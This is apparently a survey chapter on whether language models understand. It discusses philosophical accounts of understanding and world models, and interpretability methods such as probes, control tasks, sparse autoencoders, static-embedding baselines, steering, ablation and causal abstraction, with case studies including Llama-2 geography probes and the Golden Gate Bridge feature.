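The extra demands matter more for understanding some things than others. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, from their conversations. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same internal state, but it has never met her. If the therapist understands Alex and not Alex B., the difference lies entirely in its history, and no test of its activations or answers could detect it. Experience is more relevant to understanding grief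 or love. Lin separates *functional understanding*, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have, and denies that current models have the latter. Experiments on representations can provide evidence only about functional understanding.

### What a system has to grasp

Philosophers disagree about what the internal structure or the ability must include. One tradition, going back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, describes understanding as seeing connections. Someone who understands a disease grasps how its causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, rather than just knowing separate facts about it. James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" Alison Hills describes it as *cognitive control*, a set of abilities that show mastery of the relation between a fact and the reasons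 for it. On her view, a student who understands why a bridge collapsed can explain it in her own words and work out whether a similar bridge would collapse too.

A fourth account, associated with Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, says that understanding consists in bringing many facts under few principles. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes part of this idea exact. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

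L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Suppose the data are 1,000 measured distances at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. Stating the formula might take 500 bits, and correcting its predictions for air resistance might take 6 bits each, for a total of 6,500. The table needs no corrections but takes 20,000 bits to state, so it saves nothing. Memorisation is the limiting case in which the "hypothesis" grows as fast as the data.

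Freeborn thinks compression is not enough for understanding. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them compresses its training data, but it would fail on a cow on a beach. He therefore requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target without memorising them, stable links between parts of the model and parts of the target, and the ability to derive predictions from the model.

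Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations, much as the table averages its entries. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. Each understood the orbits better than the one before. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often understand some properties of their targets, but that this understanding tends to be "fractured", spread over fragments that are each reliable in a limited range.

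These accounts usually agree, since someone who has found a principle can generally also see connections and answer what-if questions. They can disagree about a network, which might compress its data well but use the result to answer only one kind of question. Philosophers also dispute whether understanding can rest on falsehoods. The formula d = ½gt², for example, is not exactly true of anything that falls through air. Some hold that such idealisations help us understand, while others reply that only their accurate parts do. Either way, being only approximately right should not by itself disqualify an internal model, because the same standard would disqualify most of physics.

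### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea of understanding as seeing connections and divide understanding in language models into three tiers, each with its own kind of mechanism. *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. It requires a feature that responds to the thing under many descriptions, activates most strongly only for that thing, and affects the output when researchers alter it.

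*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features in ways that match the facts. For a fixed fact, such as Michael Jordan's sport being basketball, researchers need to show that activating the Jordan feature increases the activation of the basketball feature, and that the model's answer depends on this link. For changing facts, such as the position in a board game, they need to read the current state from the activations after each change and show that altering the represented state changes the model's predictions to match.

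*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The evidence for it is a *circuit*, a set of connected components that carries out a general procedure. The model should correctly handle cases left out of its training, and removing the circuit should destroy this ability even if the memorised answers remain. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned a form of addition.

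Not every subject has all three tiers. No principle implies that the capital of Texas is Austin, so a person has to memorise it too. A model's lack of a general circuit for state capitals is therefore not evidence that it lacks understanding. But falling objects do obey a law, so a model that only stores distances is missing a law it could have learned.

A model that has found a principle may still be unable to find another. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. They agree on every question about the map, including routes that the mapmaker never considered. Each then receives reports of which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a different environment with the same six places. One system builds a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No number of questions about the first map could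 have revealed this difference. Wu concludes that using a representation well is not evidence of being able to acquire new ones, but does not conclude that the second system lacks understanding of the first map. Similarly, EQUATION may have received its formula from a programmer, so using the formula well is not evidence that it could find another.

### Whether a world model is enough

In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that language models understand the world to some extent because they build models of it, and he cited Othello-GPT as evidence. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that this conclusion is premature. They define a *world model* as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They give three cases in which a world model falls short of human-level understanding, though they do not deny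 that AI models could understand.

In the first, from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer made of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. The dominoes spring back up after falling, so signals can travel round loops. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. Dominoes fall along one track if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it doesn't. A world model of the dominoes can predict that a certain domino on the divisor track will stay standing, but the only explanation it provides is that the neighbouring dominoes also stay standing. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about the state of any domino.

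The second case is mathematical proof. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that a finite list contains them all, multiplying them together and adding 1. Dividing the resulting number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so that number must have a prime factor that is not on the list. A system could check that each step follows from the last without seeing why anyone would take it. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps come in that order before they will say they understand.

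The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and emit light when they jump between them. Karl Popper argued that understanding the theory requires knowing the problem it was meant to solve. The problem was that atoms emit light at separate frequencies, which classical physics could not explain. By Popper's standard, someone who could picture the jumping electrons but didn't know why Bohr proposed them would not understand the theory.

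Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that the world model in each case is too poor, and that a richer one could include "641 is prime" as a state. They say that if defenders may add any abstraction they like whenever a model falls short, no test can refute the claim that world models amount to understanding, and the added states provide all the explanation.

This answer rebuts the general claim but not a specific hypothesis made in advance. Suppose researchers propose that a network trained on the domino machine has a state for primality. They can look for that state, change it and check whether the network's prediction moves from one track to the other. They can also test what the network predicts with one more domino. A network that represents the number can predict the result at once, because 642 is even, while one that tracks dominoes has to simulate the whole cascade. The hypothesis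 could easily be false, so it is as scientific as the hypothesis about Texas.

The proof is harder to handle this way. What-if questions do capture some of what Poincaré wanted. Anyone who sees why Euclid adds 1 can see that adding 2 would not work, because the result would be divisible by 2, which is already on the list. But a step's purpose in a larger plan is not a state of the thing being modelled in any ordinary sense, so Gupta and Pruthi seem right here that tracking states and transitions is not enough.

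Bohr's theory is the weakest of the three cases because knowing what problem Bohr faced is part of understanding his theory as a piece of science, but less clearly part of understanding atoms. A model of the atom that included the light it emits would already connect the jumps with the separate frequencies. So a world model can be good evidence of understanding how a particular domain behaves, but it is much weaker evidence of understanding why a proof or a theory takes the form it does.

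### Whether one can do without the word

Deflationists think this vocabulary is out of place. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's apparent competence with meaning comes from the people who wrote its training text. It appeals to Ockham's razor to argue that if statistical pattern-matching over human text adequately explains what a model does, there is no reason to assume that the model also understands.

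Queloz and Beckmann (2026), who earlier proposed the three tiers, answer this view in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They imagine a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A complete mathematical description of the model does not help her, because the same kind of description fits both good and bad diagnoses. Calling the process pattern-matching does not help either, until she can say which patterns deserve trust.

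The model's overall record isn't enough for her to judge the diagnosis, because a model could score 95 per cent on a medical test by using shortcuts, and she asked it because her case is unusual. She would need its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what the disease is, which she is still trying to find out. So she has to ask about the process behind the answer. Does the diagnosis depend on what actually causes the disease? Is it consistent with the model's output on complications and treatment? Has the model learned a rule that covers many cases? Philosophical accounts of understanding address these same questions. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that any vocabulary able to sort trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones reintroduces the concept of understanding under another name. They call this the *reintroduction argument*, and go on to define understanding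 for models that run many mechanisms in parallel.

The argument is strong against the appeal to Ockham's razor. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient's symptoms to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and the researchers traced the answer through features for preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When they suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. Calling this pattern-matching, as a deflationist still can, does not distinguish it from a direct association between the words for the symptoms, and a doctor has good reason to care about that difference.

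Deflationists have a stronger objection. People often sort trustworthy devices from untrustworthy ones by how they work, without crediting any of them with understanding. A pocket calculator programmed with d = ½gt² tracks the structure of its domain, but hardly anyone would say that it understands falling. The reintroduction argument therefore shows that users need to distinguish between mechanisms, but not that every trustworthy mechanism amounts to understanding. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a calculator's designer has already settled what it can be trusted with, whereas nobody has done so for a language model facing a new case. They could also say that the calculator understands one thing very slightly. Both replies are reasonable, but the second uses "understands" more loosely than people ordinarily do.

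A deflationist can also accept the distinction but reject the name "understanding" because of what it implies. When a person explains a procedure well, we expect that they can carry it out. Queloz and Beckmann would keep the word, but they warn that this inference is unsafe for language models. A new term might be safer, since readers will probably keep making the inference if the word stays the same. This disagreement is about terminology, but it has practical consequences if patients or judges rely on the word.

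The most radical objection to attributing understanding to models comes from *Asymmetric Communication* (2026). It argues that models lack normative standing, which no change of architecture can give them. On a view like this, understanding what one says involves being answerable for it, as a doctor is for a diagnosis. No finding about a model's activations could refute this. But a model lacks standing for its good diagnoses as much as for its bad ones, so a doctor using it would still need some other way to tell them apart.

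## Finding a representation and ruling out word statistics

By the standards set out so far, a network can have a concept of Texas or a model of its geography only if it has a suitable internal state, so a researcher has to start by finding one. Because of superposition, that state is probably a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions rather than a single neuron. Researchers usually find such directions by training a probe, subtracting average activations or training a sparse autoencoder, but each method can produce a convincing result for the wrong reason.

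### Probes and control tasks

To probe for latitude, a researcher runs thousands of place names through a model and records one layer's activation vector for each. Let A be a matrix with these vectors as its rows, and Y the column of true latitudes. A linear probe is the list of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error of the probe's predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then tests the probe on names left out of its training. The usual score, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and predictions worse than that score below 0.

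Testing a probe on held-out names shows whether it has memorised its examples, but a probe can also learn the task itself, using information that the model encodes for other reasons. Suppose a probe is trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. An activation vector can usually be used to identify the word it came from, so the probe could learn a dictionary in which "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then do well on new sentences even if the model represented nothing about grammar.

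Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect. They gave each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The model could not have represented these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

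*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control rewards pure memorisation more than the real task does, because "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, whereas its random label never changes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to convey the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure, like Freeborn's inequality, penalises a rule's complexity as well as its errors.

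Control tasks are still in use, but they work only if the control probe can use the same shortcuts as the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The average difference was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

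### Subtracting averages

A simpler method takes the average activation vector for sentences that have some property and subtracts the average for sentences that lack it. The result is a *difference-of-means* direction. A new sentence's score is the inner product of its activation vector with that direction.

The direction depends on which sentences' average activation the researcher subtracts. Suppose activations have two dimensions, one for bodily harm and one for distress. The average activation is (1, 1) for sentences about pain, (0, 1) for sentences about fear and (0, 0) for neutral sentences. Subtracting the neutral average from the pain average gives a pain direction of (1, 1), which overlaps heavily with the fear direction, (0, 1). Subtracting the fear average instead gives (1, 0), which is at right angles to the fear direction. A researcher could use the same activations to report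 either that the model represents pain as a kind of distress or that it represents pain and distress separately.

The baseline sentences subtracted to find a direction can affect how similar it looks to other directions. In a study of pain by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, which Barenholtz (2026) re-examined in *World Properties without World Models*, the pain direction had an average cosine of 0.12 with the fear direction across open models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But the sentences they had subtracted included some about fear. When they used a neutral baseline, the cosine rose to 0.58.

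### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and averages can find only what a researcher thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that looks for features without labels. It takes an activation vector a and computes a much longer list of numbers f, from which it tries to rebuild a:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. A typical version minimises

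‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector â, and the second penalises every active entry in f, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few entries. The entries of f are called *latents*, and each corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. A researcher names a latent after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was found with this method.

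The latents need not match the features the model uses. In a larger autoencoder, one latent may split into several, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, and found separate latents for tokens that start with an uppercase L and a lowercase l. This splitting is fairly harmless, because both latents are easy to recognise.

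*Absorption* is a worse problem. In the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the direction for starting with S. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, describing "short" with two latents gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One latent that points midway between them can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. The model had the information about the first letter of "short", but anyone who relied on the first latent would conclude that it did not. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested.

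A sensible-looking label is also weak evidence that a latent is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance. On activations from real models, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. Autoencoders are therefore useful for suggesting candidate representations, but these need the same checks as any others.

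### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known use of probes to argue for a world model is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other things, through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these recordings to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each figure's year of death.

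On held-out names, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death, depending on model size. More flexible probes did little better, which suggests the information was available in linear form. The probes did badly on locations within New York City, with an R² of 0.22 to 0.36, perhaps because most of the places were obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that these results could mislead, because a probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent where countries are. If the model has a separate feature for each country, the probe can learn from its training labels to output a latitude of about 46 degrees north whenever the feature for France is active, and the corresponding latitude for every other country. It will then place each town near the middle of the right country.

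Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model had itself learned the features, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

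### The same probes on fixed word vectors

If word associations already contain the information, a probe should also succeed without a language model. A *static word embedding* gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words it occurs with in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so "Columbia University" became the midpoint between the vectors for "Columbia" and "University". He then trained the same kind of probe on the same split of the data.

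Three sets of static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 reached about 0.9 for coordinates, but the static vectors achieved more than half of that score with no network processing the name. The probe could exploit unexpected associations. For example, the vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

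Barenholtz then examined what Llama-2's advantage consisted of. He calculated how accurate one could be by always guessing the average for a place's country or a person's century. He also measured the correlation between predicted and true values within each country or century, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect linear match.

| Source of the prediction | Coordinates, R² (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries | Year of death, R² | Order within centuries |
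|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static vectors) | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B (2023) | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century alone | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 | none |

Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the true country, which removed all order within countries. R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The country averages were therefore more accurate than the original predictions, so a high R² does not show that Llama-2 has a detailed map.

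Part of Llama-2's advantage also comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Averaged word vectors cannot do this, so Barenholtz tried static vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article. These reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. For year of death, they reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2. This comparison favours the static vectors, because each one already belongs to a specific place or person, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the place names. The difference in precision is much larger than the R² scores suggest. The median error in location was 758 kilometres for Llama-2 and 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors.

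The low correlations within countries probably understate what Llama-2 contains, because a probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting countries right. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that he could predict linearly from a place's country and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 seems to contain some information about where places lie within countries that these word vectors do not supply, although it is far from a precise map. For historical figures, the same two steps gave correlations of 0.13 and then 0.03, so there is hardly any sign of a timeline within centuries.

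Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and every representation then did worse than guessing the average. This test is harsher than leaving out a country, whose neighbours remain in the training data. A probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training data. A model with a flat, linear map should pass, but one with a curved map might fail even if every place were in the right order.

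### Why word counts contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such order gets into word vectors. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Common embedding methods in effect compress a table whose entries are approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

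An entry in the table is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. For the months, the entry depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the strongest patterns in such a table are waves, and that the slowest pair of waves places the months on a circle. If each month is a step of 30 degrees, March is at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0) and December at (1, 0), next to January. Places follow a similar pattern in two dimensions, which is why a linear probe can recover coordinates from word vectors. The resulting map is a curved sheet, so the failure on unseen continents does not show that the models lack a map.

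The circle remained when the researchers deleted the entries for pairs of months from a table based on Wikipedia. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their associations with each month were enough to restore the months' order. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a similar explanation for how models arrange categories and subcategories.

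These results make it harder to treat word statistics and the world as competing explanations for a representation. The counts have a circular pattern because people write about a year that has seasons, so a vector that preserves the pattern also reflects something real. The static control shows how much of a structure is available without processing context, but not whether the structure corresponds to anything.

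Models also have structure that fixed vectors cannot supply. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for eyes that responds to the colon in a typed smiling face, whereas a static embedding gives every colon the same vector. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that different language models arrange words more similarly to one another than to static embeddings, and that scrambling the context reduces this agreement, especially in deeper layers. This is evidence that processing context adds shared structure, though agreement between models does not prove that they are right about the world.

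### Pain and emotion

The same control matters for claims about experience-like states, where readers may take a successful probe as evidence that a model feels something. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg used sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" to find a pain direction in each of 25 open models. These directions separated held-out pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, while Barenholtz reached 0.85 to 0.88 with averaged word vectors. The models had a clearer advantage on descriptions of intense positive experiences, which all of them separated from descriptions of pain. The averaged word vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71 on that task.

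Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never named the character's emotion. But a story about a man who has lost his job, faces arrest and has been abandoned by his wife contains many words that tend to occur near "desperate", even if it never uses that word. Barenholtz did not have the original stories, so he used 709 that another model had written from the same instructions. Using averaged word vectors, he identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of held-out stories, compared with 8.3 per cent for random guessing. Word statistics could therefore still explain the directions even though the stories never name the emotion.

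Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal world models or emotional states. The largest model he probed was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones may contain more. His method cannot address experiments that change a model's activations and observe its behaviour, or tests that keep the wording nearly constant and vary one quantity, which Sofroniew and colleagues also ran. He recommends reporting every decoding result alongside the result from static vectors for the same items, and asking whether the model only sorts the items more finely or represents a different kind of structure.

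### Improbable and impossible events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a distinction that seems to require knowledge of how the world works. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and "with yesterday" nonsensical. They ran such sentences through models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 13 billion weights, and used the activations at the final full stop to compute difference-of-means directions between the categories.

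In models with at least 2 billion weights, these directions sorted sentences from other collections at least as well as the model's sentence probabilities did, and often much better. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, a release from Brown University, reports roughly 85 per cent accuracy in distinguishing improbable from impossible events. The impossible sentences used to compute the directions broke physical laws, but the directions also transferred to new kinds of case, including biological impossibilities such as a person about to be born with two wings.

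The directions also predicted where people disagree. Every respondent said that staying awake for 5 hours was possible, but only 53 per cent said so for 5 days and 5 per cent for 5 years. Lepori and colleagues used the directions in Gemma 2 9B to fit a simple formula to people's answers about other scenarios. For these three, the formula predicted 94, 67 and 25 per cent, while one based on sentence probability predicted about 60 per cent for each.

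Lepori and colleagues compared their directions with sentence probability, random directions and the main directions of variation in the activations, but not with static word vectors. Some of their test sentences still rule out the simplest word-vector explanation, that the directions reflect only the average of a sentence's word vectors. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so their averaged vectors are identical, but the models' directions reliably separated such pairs.

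But those pairs contrast probable events with nonsense. The sentences that contrast improbable with impossible events use different words, such as "snow" and "fire", so static vectors might separate many of them. A sentence's score from averaged vectors is the average of its words' scores, so changing "hours" to "years" must shift the score equally in any two sentences of the same length. Yet the change makes "someone stayed awake for five hours" impossible and "someone stayed married for five hours" more ordinary. If the score along a model's direction moved the right way in both cases, fixed scores for single words could not explain it.

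## Testing whether the model uses the representation

A probe that recovers latitude from Llama-2's activations does not show that Llama-2 uses latitude. Later layers respond to particular directions in the residual stream, and anything at right angles to those directions has no effect on them. Suppose an activation vector is (5, 2), where the first number encodes latitude and the second encodes country, and the later layers compute 0 × 5 + 1 × 2. A probe can recover the latitude perfectly, but changing the 5 to 50 leaves the result at 2.

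Such unused information is probably common, because a network's activations usually preserve most of what was in the input. It may also explain some of the failures Ravulapalli and colleagues found in OPT-1.3B, whose activations often contained the right pairing when the model gave a wrong one. To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see what happens to the output.

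### Being used for what it carries

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Yetman takes no position on whether all four conditions are necessary.

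The information condition has an exact form. If H(z) is the uncertainty about z in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state R is known, then R carries

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

bits of information about z. Suppose Texas is relevant to half of a set of prompts, so that H(z) is 1 bit. If a feature's being on or off indicates correctly in 90 per cent of cases whether Texas is relevant, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and the feature carries 0.53.

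Almost any state carries information about a great many things, so whether it represents one of them depends mostly on the other three conditions. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but a driver navigating by the map doesn't use that information. A causal effect is not enough either, because someone could use the map to soak up spilled milk, and its street plan would play no part in that.

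If a state inside a model represents parts of speech, removing it should make the model worse at grammar. If removing it only makes the model worse at telling dogs from horses, the state affects the output, but not as a representation of parts of speech. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the internal state the *vehicle* and what it represents its *content*. Experimenters can change only the vehicle, so they have to infer the content from whether the output changes as it should if the state had that content.

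### Steering, ablation and interchange

*Steering* adds a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activation vector a:

a′ = a + αv.

Steering tests whether strengthening a feature is enough to change the output in the expected way. A common variant, *clamping*, fixes the feature's strength at a chosen value.

*Ablation* removes the feature instead, to test whether the output depends on it. If v has length 1, the new vector is

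a′ = a − (a · v)v.

Removing the component of a = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) gives (0, 4). Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version of this on the Dallas prompt, clamping features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" did the reverse. One would expect this selectivity if the two groups carry different information, but not if suppression just disrupted the model.

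Ablation can miss a state that the model uses. In the Dallas case, the shortcut to Austin and the route through Texas might each have been enough to produce the answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that such redundancy is pervasive in language models. Yetman compares it to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, and suggests rerunning the model with each cause removed in turn. But the house would burn both times, just as it would if neither cause mattered, so the researcher also has to remove both together. If ablating a candidate leaves the output unchanged, the candidate is doubtful but not refuted.

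An *interchange intervention* tests a more precise prediction. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, say the one about Oakland, and records the part of the activations that supposedly holds the state. The researcher then runs the model on the Dallas prompt, replaces the same part of the activations with the recorded one, and lets the model finish. If that part holds the state and the model uses it, the model should answer "Sacramento".

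The same swap could also succeed if the part held only the word "Sacramento" rather than a representation of California. To distinguish these cases, one could change the Dallas prompt to ask for the state's largest city. A swapped-in representation of California should then produce "Los Angeles", while a stored answer would still produce "Sacramento".

### Causal abstraction

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm, such as "find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital". The formal relation between the network and the algorithm is called *causal abstraction*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out several versions of it, and the one that researchers generally use in practice goes roughly as follows.

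Let V be an intermediate variable of the algorithm A, such as the state, and let V(x) be its value on input x. Let h(x) be the activation vector of the network N at some layer. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that rewrites h as a new list of numbers. One block of the list, φ_V, is supposed to hold V, and the rest, φ_R, holds everything else. For a base input b and a source input s, the swapped activation vector is

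h* = φ⁻¹(φ_V(h(s)), φ_R(h(b))).

Then A is a causal abstraction of N under φ if, for every b and s,

N(b, h ← h*) = A(b, V ← V(s)).

The left side is the network's output on b after the swap. The right side is the algorithm's output on b when V takes the value it has on s. If s and b are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the condition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same output without a swap. For an algorithm with several variables, the condition must hold for swaps of any combination of them.

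Real networks rarely satisfy this perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Researchers need a baseline to interpret this number. If V has two equally common values and the researcher picks inputs at random, the algorithm predicts that half of the swaps will leave the answer unchanged. Swaps that had no effect would therefore score 50 per cent on a network that solves the task.

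### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment used the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) found the feature with a sparse autoencoder of about 34 million latents, which they trained on the residual stream halfway through the model.

They first checked when the feature was active. Its *sensitivity* is how reliably it activates when the bridge is the topic. This is hard to measure because nobody has an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

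The *specificity* of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is how reliably the text is about the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text that the label cleanly describes. The label fitted the strongest activations well, but some weaker ones occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. Both can be correct if most activations are weak. In that case, the label is accurate only for strong activations, although those have the most influence on the model's output.

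When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI and had none. After researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model answered that it was the bridge and described its orange colour, towers and suspension cables, as Beckmann and Queloz recount. The result is a real test of the feature's label because the label was based only on texts in which the feature was active, and the question about physical form was not one of them.

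Amplifying a Golden Gate Bridge feature gives only limited evidence about how the model uses it. Amplifying any direction that made the model more likely to produce words about the bridge would have a similar effect, whether or not the model used that direction to answer questions about the bridge. It would be more informative to suppress the feature when it is active at ordinary strengths and ask the model which strait the famous orange bridge in San Francisco crosses.

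Templeton and colleagues found another feature in the same model that provides better evidence. It was active on the names of program functions that add numbers, including a function that did so only by calling another one. They gave the model a function that multiplies its two inputs, asked what it returns for 1 and 2, and clamped this feature to five times its maximum activation. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum. The model had to add the numbers in the prompt to get this answer, so a tendency to talk about addition would not produce it by itself.

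### A diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

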